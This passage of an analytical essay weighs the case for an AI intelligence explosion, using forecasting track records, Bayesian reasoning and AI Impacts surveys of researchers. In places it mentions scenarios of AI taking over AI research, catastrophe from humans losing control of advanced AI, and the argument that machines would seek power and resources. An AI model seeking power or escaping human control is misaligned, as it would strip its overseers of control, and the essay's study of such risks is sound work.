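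Horgan's account also shows how a first reaction can rest on a mistake about what someone believes. In Scientific American he recalls that a 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. When they talked again, Yudkowsky listed their differences. He didn't think anyone could use the growth of computing power to predict when AI would arrive, didn't expect the first superhuman minds to come from people merging with machines, and thought the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than in the forty years after that. Yudkowsky's wife, who answered without seeing his replies, said she confidently expected an intelligence explosion but was less sure of the other ideas people attach to the singularity.

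Each extra detail makes a story less probable, even when it makes the story more vivid. Yudkowsky gave the example of a 1982 forecasting congress, where one group of experts estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that diplomatic relations with it would break down completely. Their figure was higher than another group's estimate for the breakdown alone, though two events together can't be more likely than one of them. So it is fair to count every added prediction, including the date and the victory over death, against Kurzweil's full account. But one part of an improbable account can still be quite likely. Someone who rejects Good's claim because of the predictions attached to it makes the experts' mistake in reverse, by treating the part as if it were as improbable as the whole.

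Horgan had called the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from climate change, war and inequality, and he asked Yudkowsky why this was wrong. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was trying "to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". Some people will be escapist whether or not a self-improving AI would take off, so the fact that some believers are escapists is weak evidence. What such an AI would do depends on facts about algorithms. Yudkowsky compared the sceptic to someone who denies that there are goblins in the closet because only foolish people believe in them, and said the right method is to look in the closet.

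Nobody could test the claim directly, because the machine didn't exist, but Yudkowsky thought there was indirect evidence for it. Work on chess programs did not bring smaller and smaller gains once the programs beat the best players, which suggested that human engineers could push machines past the human level. Our ancestors did not need vastly larger brains than chimpanzees, and John von Neumann did not need a vastly larger head than his neighbours, which suggested that intelligence does not become very hard to increase near the human level. These observations count for something, though probably less than Yudkowsky suggested. AI research is messier than work on chess programs, which people improved with the help of ever faster computers and could test clearly by playing games.

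### When the first reaction misleads

In Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Scott Alexander describes a man who hears about evolution, finds it absurd that monkeys could turn into humans, and gives the question no further thought. The man is clearly doing something wrong, but he is using the same heuristic that protects other people from nonsense. To tell the cases apart, Alexander cites Yudkowsky, who names three circumstances in which the heuristic becomes a bias.

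A claim's strangeness should count less against it in three cases. The first is when somebody knows the underlying laws. Unsupported objects usually fall, so a rising one sounds absurd, but anyone who can calculate the lift of a helium balloon should trust the calculation. The second is when solid research contradicts a familiar rule. The third is when the familiar rules are themselves changing, and Yudkowsky thinks they always do over fifty years or so. In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest was charged with fraud, partly for the "absurd" statement that radio would carry the human voice across the Atlantic before many years, which engineers achieved two years later.

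Yudkowsky goes too far when he concludes that people who cried "absurd" at predictions over the past few centuries would have done better to say "I don't know". People remember De Forest because he was right, and have mostly forgotten the promoters of 1913 whose absurd promises came to nothing. Suppose, generously, that one strange prediction in ten comes true, and that a sceptic gives each a 1 per cent chance. The sceptic is overconfident, but still does better than someone who always answers 50 per cent, even on the logarithmic score, a standard measure that heavily penalises forecasters when something they thought nearly impossible happens. The sceptic would do worse only by giving each prediction less than about one chance in a thousand. The heuristic therefore works fairly well for judging a prediction unlikely, but poorly for ruling it out.

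Strangeness should count against the singularity, though not against a balloon, because an engineer can calculate a balloon's lift but no theory of intelligence lets anyone calculate the returns to AI research. Measurements of those returns, r, are too uncertain to replace such a theory.

### Is there an ordinary future to prefer?

People who call a predicted future strange are usually comparing it with one in which life goes on much as it does now and the economy grows by a few per cent a year. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses a calculation about compound growth to argue that this can't continue in the long run.

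An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it will have doubled some 234 times, and its size relative to today's will be

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70.

Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms. Nobody could bring in more within 8,200 years, because even light would take far longer than that to leave the galaxy. So every atom would have to support at least three economies the size of today's world economy. People have already been farming for longer than 8,200 years. Energy would run out sooner. If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, or tenfold each century, people would need the output of every star in the galaxy within about 2,500 years.

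Economic value doesn't depend only on how much matter is used, since a good song needs no more atoms than a bad one. Karnofsky returned to this point in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, reporting that his readers disagreed. Some thought 8,200 years of growth so obviously impossible that it needed no argument. Others thought creativity could keep raising the quality of life without using more materials. But a civilisation that fitted several of today's world economies into each atom would have changed more than people have in all of history so far, so the second group is also imagining an extraordinary future.

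Growth therefore cannot continue at its current rate indefinitely. Karnofsky describes three possibilities: it fades away, a catastrophe ends it, or it accelerates until it reaches a physical limit. An economy that doubled every year could grow for about 250 years before reaching the atom problem, and one that doubled every month could grow for about 20. The economy has accelerated over the past several thousand years, although acceleration sounds like the least likely of the three possibilities. David Roodman of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, fitted a curve to that history, and it reached infinity during this century. Karnofsky takes this to mean that growth would become as fast as possible before reaching physical limits, and he notes that people dispute whether Roodman chose the right kind of curve.

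In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky extends the argument to the galaxy. He thinks there is a good chance that AI will cause a productivity explosion by 2100, after which people or their machines could start to settle other stars. That would put everyone now alive at the very beginning of the galaxy's inhabited period, and he admits that this oddity was probably the main reason he rejected these ideas for years. A more cautious person might expect settlement to start in 500 years, or 100,000. On a chart of the galaxy's history the difference is less than one pixel wide, so this person also believes that we live at an extraordinary moment. Someone who says settlement will never happen has to be confident about the limits of technology, what everyone will choose to do, or human extinction. Karnofsky puts the chance that it never happens at more than half, but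 he would feel very strange calling that overwhelmingly likely.

Karnofsky's arithmetic is a good reply to anyone who thinks that expecting no change needs no defence. It gives much less support to the singularity, which is supposed to come soon. Another eighty years of growth at 2 per cent would make the economy about five times as large, which is physically possible, and growth could slow gradually after that. A reader can accept the arithmetic and still expect nothing remarkable within their grandchildren's lifetimes. Judging whether the break will come in this century or the sixtieth requires evidence about AI.

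### Putting a number on strangeness

One way to be fair to both sides is to base a claim's starting probability on how strange it is, then revise that probability as evidence arrives. Bayes's theorem is the mathematical rule for calculating how much to revise it.

Suppose that 2 per cent of claims that sound as strange as the singularity are true. Out of 1,000 such claims, 20 are true and 980 are false. Suppose also that a certain kind of evidence exists for every true claim but for only one in twenty false ones, which makes it 20 times as likely when a claim is true. Then 20 true claims and 49 false ones have this evidence, so 29 per cent of the 69 claims that have it are true.

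A firm sceptic who then sees strong evidence should therefore still think the claim probably false, but give it nearly one chance in three. Nielsen's method produced about 17 per cent in the worked example, and critics could complain that he had ruled out very low estimates from the start. The starting point here is a fifth of the lowest value he allowed for human-level AI, and the result is still too high to dismiss.

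The result does depend on both inputs, as the table shows.

| Starting probability | Evidence 5 times likelier if true | 20 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |
| 2 in 100 | 9% | 29% | 67% |
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 69% | 92% |

The choice of row depends on which claims count as similar. Even 1 in 1,000 may be too high if the singularity is grouped with prophecies of a new age, while 1 in 10 looks too low if it is grouped with machines that many specialists in the field believe they can build. There is no rule for choosing the group, so sensible people can disagree about the row before looking at any evidence.

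People also tend to overrate how much their evidence favours one side. In the interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky used the example of Mormons, who learn to expect a burning feeling in the heart as a sign that the Book of Mormon is true. People who expect a feeling often have it, so it would be common even if the book were false, and it can't overcome a low starting probability. Fast progress in AI has a milder form of the same weakness as evidence. We would expect it before an intelligence explosion, but we would also expect a good deal of it if AI were going to become a very important technology of the usual kind. If fast progress were certain before an explosion and had an even chance otherwise, seeing it would only raise the probability of an explosion from 2 per cent to about 4 per cent. It would also be wrong to multiply the effects of ten impressive test results as if they were independent,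 when the same few models produced them all.

### Predictions that came too early

The outside view also depends on a track record, and early predictions about AI have a very poor one. The researchers who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field got its name, told funders in their proposal to expect "a significant advance" on problems such as language and self-improvement from ten men working for two months. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, a book excerpt that recounts this, traces the field's cycle of hype and disappointment to that proposal.

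The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists many of the worst failed predictions. Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially" solved within a generation. In 1970 he predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Good's ultraintelligent machine didn't arrive within the twentieth century. Yudkowsky guessed in 2001 that a self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

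These people were not cranks or salesmen, and they all erred in the same direction, which is real evidence against trusting the next confident date. But a collection of incorrect predictions can't give a failure rate, because it leaves out the correct ones. The Archive's marking is also rough in places. It records a failure in 2021 for Yudkowsky's 1996 description of researchers who double their own speed, although the passage it quotes contains no date and counts time only from when machines reach human level. A prediction can also set too early a date and still be right about what is possible. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it happened after 39.

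Kurzweil's record is harder to score, partly because he made so many predictions. He reviewed his own forecasts for 2009 and judged 86 per cent of them correct, but critics have disputed that figure because so many of the forecasts were loose enough to allow more than one verdict. The Archive quotes him as predicting in 1999 that by 2019 computers would "routinely pass the Turing Test", and counts this as a failure. But his later books put the passing of the test at the end of the 2020s. A scorer has to decide whether he moved the date by ten years or the quotation simplifies what he wrote, and also how much credit to give a prediction that comes true a few years late. Kurzweil will seem a poor forecaster if such predictions get no credit, though a scorer who gives them partial credit may think him a good one with a bias towards optimism.

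### Predictions that came too late

Researchers don't always expect too much of AI, which makes their forecasts harder to correct. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI experts predicted when machines would reach 32 milestones. Some years later, in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their predictions with events and concluded that overall they had got it "just right".

Since then, mistaken forecasts have mostly been too late. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when companies could afford enough computing power to train an AI with human abilities. Her range of dates centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that her premises held up remarkably well but that her date now looks about twenty years too late. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in October 2023 thought AI was 27 years from solving a long-standing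 mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which a foundation offered a million dollars. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers in a similar survey put the date at about 2054, slightly further away than before. AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

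The 2024 figure and the count of solved problems come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares several groups' forecasts with the eighteen months that followed. Benjamin Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were generally slightly too optimistic, and anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

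Many of these forecasts come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute launched the project in June 2025 to survey experts, superforecasters and members of the public regularly. Most of its superforecasters earned the title by ranking in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The tournament was about world politics, so it tested how well they judge evidence much more than what they know about AI.

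The table gives the main results. FrontierMath is a collection of extremely hard mathematical problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a similar test for programming. Task length, as measured by METR, is the time a human expert would need for the longest tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
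| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Median LEAP expert: 14% in 2026. Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
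| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | "AI 2027": $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect by now | No large effect |

(The revenue figures are annualised, meaning that they multiply current sales up to a full year.)

Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the experts' programming forecast, from LEAP's survey in late 2025. The median expert expected a score of 33 per cent by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached that level soon after the survey closed, about five years early. The miss is less striking than it sounds because the test set contained only fifteen problems, as one reader pointed out. The new model solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three.

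"AI 2027" is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. Many readers thought it wildly aggressive, but its revenue forecast was too low. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events are moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. At a steady pace in that range, an event predicted for two years after publication would happen after 27 to 34 months. The range is less certain than it looks, because the measured pace depends on the baseline. An earlier review by the AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, was growing at 1.04 times the speed implied by the project's model, but only 0.66 times the speed of the curve it had published, which contained an error.

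Todd scores his own forecasts too. Of the formal ones he made for LEAP, three fell within the range he had given and two were much too low. He had put the chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. He blames two mistakes. After AI progress sped up in 2024, he guessed that future progress would fall halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread percentage scores. On many tests, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20.

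His candour is useful, though not disinterested, because he chose which forecasts to include and almost every error he admits supports his article's thesis. But his word isn't the only evidence for the direction of the error. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and 38 of its questions had definite answers by mid-2025. The institute's summary of the results, *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk*, finds that both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. It also finds the two groups about equally accurate, whereas Todd ranks the superforecasters lower. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, the superforecasters gave human-level AI a 20.5 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 and the experts gave it 45.5 per cent. Because the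 two groups did about equally well on the settled questions, the superforecasters' status alone is no reason to prefer their lower figure.

When LEAP repeated one of its first questions in spring 2026, experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger effect on society than they had expected nine months earlier (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, 2026).

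### Scores and consequences

The company leaders look less accurate under stricter scoring. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), another anonymous project, marks public predictions as right or wrong on the date they named. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one was correct, a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five cases are too few to estimate a success rate. But the Ledger's results are compatible with Todd's verdict, since a leader whose predictions usually come true six months or a year late will usually miss a fixed date. That delay matters a great deal to someone planning around 2027, but hardly at all to someone who wants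 to know whether AI will ever reach a given level.

Gary Marcus, the psychologist who had doubted GPT-3, takes a much harsher view of the record. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he quotes with approval the writer Casey Mock, who says that the predictions of people who warn of AI catastrophe have been wrong "nearly without exception". Much of Mock's complaint is that these people failed to foresee how the US government would behave once they had persuaded it that AI was decisive. Marcus's own record of predicting what AI would be able to do is mixed at best. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the coming breakthroughs in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

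The sceptics have a stronger case about AI's effects than about its capabilities. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, grants that people who predicted rapid improvement have clearly been right. He thinks this makes it more puzzling that growth, job losses and upheaval in daily life haven't followed. The last row of the table supports him. So does Open Philanthropy's 2023 analysis of a forecasting contest with cash prizes. It found that forecasters had underestimated AI's test scores and, to a lesser extent, overestimated its economic indicators. The main exception is revenue, which nearly everyone has underestimated.

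Tests may also overstate what AI can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a test needs tasks with a clear right answer, which real work seldom has. He compares the scenario and METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in practice. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either projection implied. These data may partly reflect which jobs employees choose to hand over, so they could understate what the models can do, but they are still more relevant to an intelligence explosion than a score on a mathematics test.

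A survey analysed by the research group Epoch AI and two partners offers a small test of whether people who expect the singularity soon are better forecasters than people who don't. At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the year's developments in AI. Most followed the subject closely, and half expected HLMI by 2030. As a group they predicted AI test scores well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. They were too low on a cybersecurity test, at 62 per cent against 82, and somewhat too high on a test of software repairs. They expected the leading companies' annualised revenue to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, by a margin that chance could easily explain. In the terms of the Bayesian example, the year's results were about as likely on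 one view as on the other, so they give little reason to change the probability.

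## How many AI researchers accept the idea?

AI researchers disagree widely about the intelligence explosion, and most of the evidence on their opinions comes from one series of surveys. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at certain leading AI conferences, so the answers come from working researchers generally, not just those who give interviews.

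### The direct question

One question in the series tests belief in Good's argument almost directly. Researchers consider the argument that the feedback loop from AI-run research "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster" in under five years, then choose one of five ranges for the chance that it is broadly correct. Grace and colleagues report that the median choice was 41–60 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

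The full spread of answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) shows that the field leaned towards doubt, at least in 2016, rather than being evenly balanced.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of researchers in 2016 |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% |
| 61–80% | 17% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% |

Twenty-nine per cent thought the argument more likely right than wrong, and 50 per cent thought it more likely wrong than right. The median answer was at the lower edge of the middle range, and would have fallen into the range below if a few people had answered differently.

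The question is easier to agree with than a forecast because it is conditional. Respondents consider what would follow if AI did nearly all research, so they can accept the argument and still think that AI will never do so. The claim is also only that the loop "could" have this effect. But the question covers technology as a whole, which makes it harder to agree with. Someone who expects AI to improve its own software very quickly, but expects drug trials and power stations to take as long as ever, might reasonably choose a low range.

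Far fewer people answered the question about Good's argument than took the surveys. To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts gives most questions to a random selection of participants, and it divided its questions about an intelligence explosion among three groups. The question about Good's argument went to 232 people in 2016, 386 in 2022 and 299 in 2023. With 299 answers, chance alone can shift a percentage by about six points in either direction, so the results can show that the field is divided but can't reveal a small change in opinion.

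### Doubts about speed

The other two groups had to forecast what would happen after the arrival of HLMI. These were their median answers in 2023.

| Event | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress worldwide becomes dramatically faster | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

A researcher who gives an intelligence explosion a 20 per cent chance doesn't expect one, but that chance isn't negligible. It is slightly higher than the chance of rolling a six with one die. Grace and colleagues interpret the answers in the same way. Their median participant did not expect an explosion but gave the possibility substantial weight.

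The thirty-year column matters more for Chalmers's argument, which allows decades for the last step, to superintelligence (roughly the event in the table's last row). The typical researcher thinks this step is more likely than not to happen on Chalmers's schedule, but most doubt that it will take only a year or two.

These forecasts all assume that HLMI has arrived, and the 2023 survey gave that an even chance of happening by 2047. Halving the figures in the table's last row roughly corrects for this, giving a 5 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2049 and a 30 per cent chance by 2077. Both are minimum figures, since HLMI might arrive well before 2047 and leave more time for superintelligence to follow. They also combine answers to two questions that were put to different people, so there may be no researcher who holds the combined view.

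A 50 per cent chance for Good's argument and a 20 per cent chance of dramatically faster progress within two years seem at odds, but they can be reconciled. The argument's time limit is five years, and laboratories may take some time to hand research over to machines even after machines can do all of it more cheaply. But many respondents may also have had no settled view and given whatever number seemed reasonable for each question.

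The answers hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, although ChatGPT appeared in between and the expected date of HLMI moved much closer. Only one of the five medians changed, rising from 50 per cent to the 60 per cent shown in the table. I suspect this is more because few researchers had studied the question than because they understood that better models are weak evidence about r. Only 7.6 per cent said in 2023 that they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would come.

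### The date of HLMI

AI Impacts took its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. By then the answers were well over a year old, which is a long time in this field. The Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu reports that the date by which researchers saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved to 2042, 18 years after they answered. In 2016, that date was 45 years away.

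The surveys also cover full automation of labour, the point at which machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The next table gives the year by which each event has an even chance of happening.

| Survey | Researchers | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

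The dates in the last two columns are between 56 and 104 years apart, though they ought to be nearly the same. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that outperforms surgeons at every task can also do a surgeon's job. Grace and colleagues admit that they don't know why the dates differ so much.

They suggest some possible explanations. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that no major disruption interrupts science. The question about occupations follows questions on lorry drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about these specific jobs first may make people more cautious about "every occupation". Some people may also have estimated when employers would actually replace their staff, although the instructions were to consider only what was feasible.

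In 2023 the same participants named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Computing and mathematics was the most common category, with 91 answers, compared with 56 for doctors, nurses and other health workers. People who think AI research will be among the last jobs automated would expect any intelligence explosion to come very late. The participants may have been right about their own jobs, but AI's recent successes in mathematics make their guess look worse than it did in 2023.

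Even with a single definition of HLMI, two ways of asking the question produced very different dates. Half the participants said how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50 per cent likely, and their combined answer in 2023 was 17 years. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and their answers implied 34 years. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two methods, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

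That date also depends on statistical choices, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Each person supplies three points, each a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's points and then average the curves. The type of curve they use always reaches 100 per cent eventually, so they count someone who thinks HLMI may never come as expecting it very late. And if someone gives only a 20 per cent chance within fifty years, the shape of the curve alone determines the date at which that person's forecast reaches 50 per cent.

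Neither 2042 nor 2098 is reliable enough to plan around. The direction of change is more reliable, because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical across surveys, and both dates have moved closer in each survey since 2022.

### The chance of catastrophe

In the most widely quoted result, the median researcher in the 2024 survey gave a 10 per cent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. Portfolio.hu reports that, across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent at 25 per cent or more.

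These figures are only indirect evidence of belief in a singularity, because someone might fear that a dictator or a terrorist will use AI that is no more intelligent than its owner. One version of the question comes closer to the subject by asking about catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. In 2023 the median answer to it was 10 per cent, twice the median for catastrophe caused by AI in any way. Both medians can't be right, because the broader category includes the narrower one. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but as a group they made the same mistake as the experts at the 1982 forecasting congress.

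When the 2023 results came out, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey. Grace concedes part of the criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends her methods. The question covers humanity's lasting loss of power as well as extinction, and she doesn't know how respondents divided their 5 per cent between the two. Some of their written comments suggest that literal extinction was the smaller part.

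Researchers seem much calmer in their answers to other questions. In a different survey, more than 4,000 of them were asked to name their main concern in their own words, and only 3 per cent named a threat to humanity's existence, according to Portfolio.hu. In Grace's 2023 survey, 55 per cent said that other people's worries about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. These answers are consistent with the figures on catastrophe, because a researcher can give extinction a 5 per cent chance but worry more about faked videos and think most newspaper coverage of killer robots is wrong.

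### Who answered

Of the researchers Grace's team invited, 17 per cent responded in 2022, 15 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024. In 2024 the team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. In the worst case, if every researcher who ignored the 2024 survey considered catastrophe very unlikely, the 51 per cent of respondents who gave it at least one chance in ten would make up only about 5 per cent of those invited.

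A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the third survey, argued that many AI researchers aren't worried about AI and so may not have opened the survey. The reader suspected that they would have answered differently from those who did.

Grace's reply is fairly convincing. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment, so even people with little interest in the subject had a reason to take part. About 95 per cent of those who answered one question continued to the end, so it is unlikely that many sceptics quit when extinction came up. Her best evidence comes from the participants who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined to spread alarm, and their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 5 per cent, the same as everyone else's.

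In 2024 she also gave people a link to explain why they were declining. Of the many thousands who declined, twelve used it. Two of the twelve objected to what such surveys might lead to, and one of these two said that long-term risks draw attention away from present problems. Twelve answers are too few to settle anything, but they show that some people decline because of their opinions.

The checks on the catastrophe question only partly apply to the explosion question. A researcher who thinks all long-range forecasting is silly might ignore any invitation that mentions the future of AI, and would probably also have given Good's argument a low score. On the other hand, researchers who took their first degrees in Asia expect HLMI about 11 years sooner than others do, and in 2023 they were less likely than average to reply. Correcting for this would make the forecast date for HLMI earlier.

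Employees of the frontier AI companies are probably under-represented too, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds the researchers it surveys. Most attempts to automate AI research take place at these companies, so the surveys miss many of the people who can best observe that work. If the employees share their employers' views, including them would raise the figures, since Portfolio.hu notes that the typical outside expert expects much less progress than the companies' leaders do. It is less clear that the figures would be more accurate, because the employees' answers may be biased by what they stand to gain.

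### Other samples

Even before today's language models, opinion was split between a fast explosion and a slow one. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people how soon superintelligence would follow machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10 per cent chance within two years and 75 per cent within thirty. About two thirds of the participants came from two conferences, one on the theory of AI and one on artificial general intelligence, whose visitors were presumably more interested in the idea than most. Among the 29 drawn from a list of the most cited AI researchers, the medians were lower, at 5 and 50 per cent. Grace's much larger groups later gave similar answers.

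In 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree. They tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that people might be unable to control. Although 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that machines with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and resources. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

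Some sceptics might change their minds if they read more. But people who already find a danger plausible are the most likely to read about it, and many people reject an idea without studying the case for it. In Grace's surveys, too, respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates of catastrophe, and the surveys can't separate the two explanations either.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts on its LEAP panel to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by that year was the closest match to reality. Their forecast was 23 per cent, which *Introducing LEAP* originally reported, not quite accurately, as the chance they gave the scenario.

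Two experts could both answer 23 per cent while expecting very different verdicts from the panel. One might be certain that 23 in every 100 panellists would choose the rapid scenario and the rest something slower, which would leave no chance of a majority choosing it. The other might see a 46 per cent chance that half the panel would choose it, and otherwise expect nobody to. A scenario can also be the closest match without having come true in every detail.

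Asking indirectly was sensible, because someone has to judge whether a vague scenario has happened. The mistake was in how the institute reported the result. After complaints from readers, including a blogger called titotal, the institute changed its text to give the result in the terms of the original question. The corrected figure still suggests that experts expect a sizeable minority of their colleagues to see rapid progress by 2030, but it can't be read as the probability of a singularity, or even of the scenario.

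The most recent evidence, which is also the most limited, is a survey of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews conducted in the first nine days of October 2026. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26 per cent said that recursive self-improvement already exists, another 21 per cent expected it within two years, and only 3 per cent said it would never happen. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI.

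The 26 per cent was 27 people, and with a sample of this size the true figure could be anywhere from about 18 to 35 per cent. The definition was also loose, requiring that a system contribute to a better version of itself, which could then continue the process with little human help. A researcher whose company uses an AI model to write much of the code for the next one might well say yes, even if people still chose every experiment.

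The question also sets no minimum speed, so self-improvement that soon stalled would still count. Only about 6 per cent of the same researchers thought superintelligence already exists, so most of those who believe the self-improvement loop has started think it has not yet produced superintelligence. About 64 per cent found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would become a major risk to humanity within five years.

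## Who has changed their mind, and who remains unconvinced?

A survey records what people think at one moment, but rarely why. A few well-known researchers have written enough over the years to show what they used to believe and what changed their minds. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin known for his work in quantum computing, has written the fullest record.

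### Aaronson, from 2008 to 2026

Aaronson answered Kurzweil's book with an essay, *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008). He shared most of Kurzweil's hopes and knew of no law of physics that superhuman machines would break, but he doubted they would arrive as soon as Kurzweil predicted. He explained that theoretical computer scientists often face questions they can state perfectly but have no idea how to answer, so they learn to look for an easier question that has to be answered first. In his view, human-level AI depended on many such questions, and nobody could judge how far away it was.

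His own experience supported this view. At twelve he tried to write a program that would pass the Turing test, but got stuck on the part that had to understand the question. At Cornell he programmed football-playing robots and learned a lot about making them pass a ball, but very little about intelligence. If forced to guess, he would have called human-level AI "a slog of many more centuries or millennia".

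His other reasons had less to do with AI. He thought that the further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover that it was the wrong one, and that enough clever people were already thinking about the singularity. He also gave some weight to the doomsday argument, which holds that a typical human should not expect to be among the very first of a vast number. That counts against a long and glorious future for humanity. He doubted, too, that machines could be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. Above a certain threshold every computer can simulate every other, though at different speeds, so people might be able to follow a superhuman mind in "extreme slow motion".

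Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that powered flight looked fifty years off or impossible when it was a hundred years off, and still did when it was five years off.

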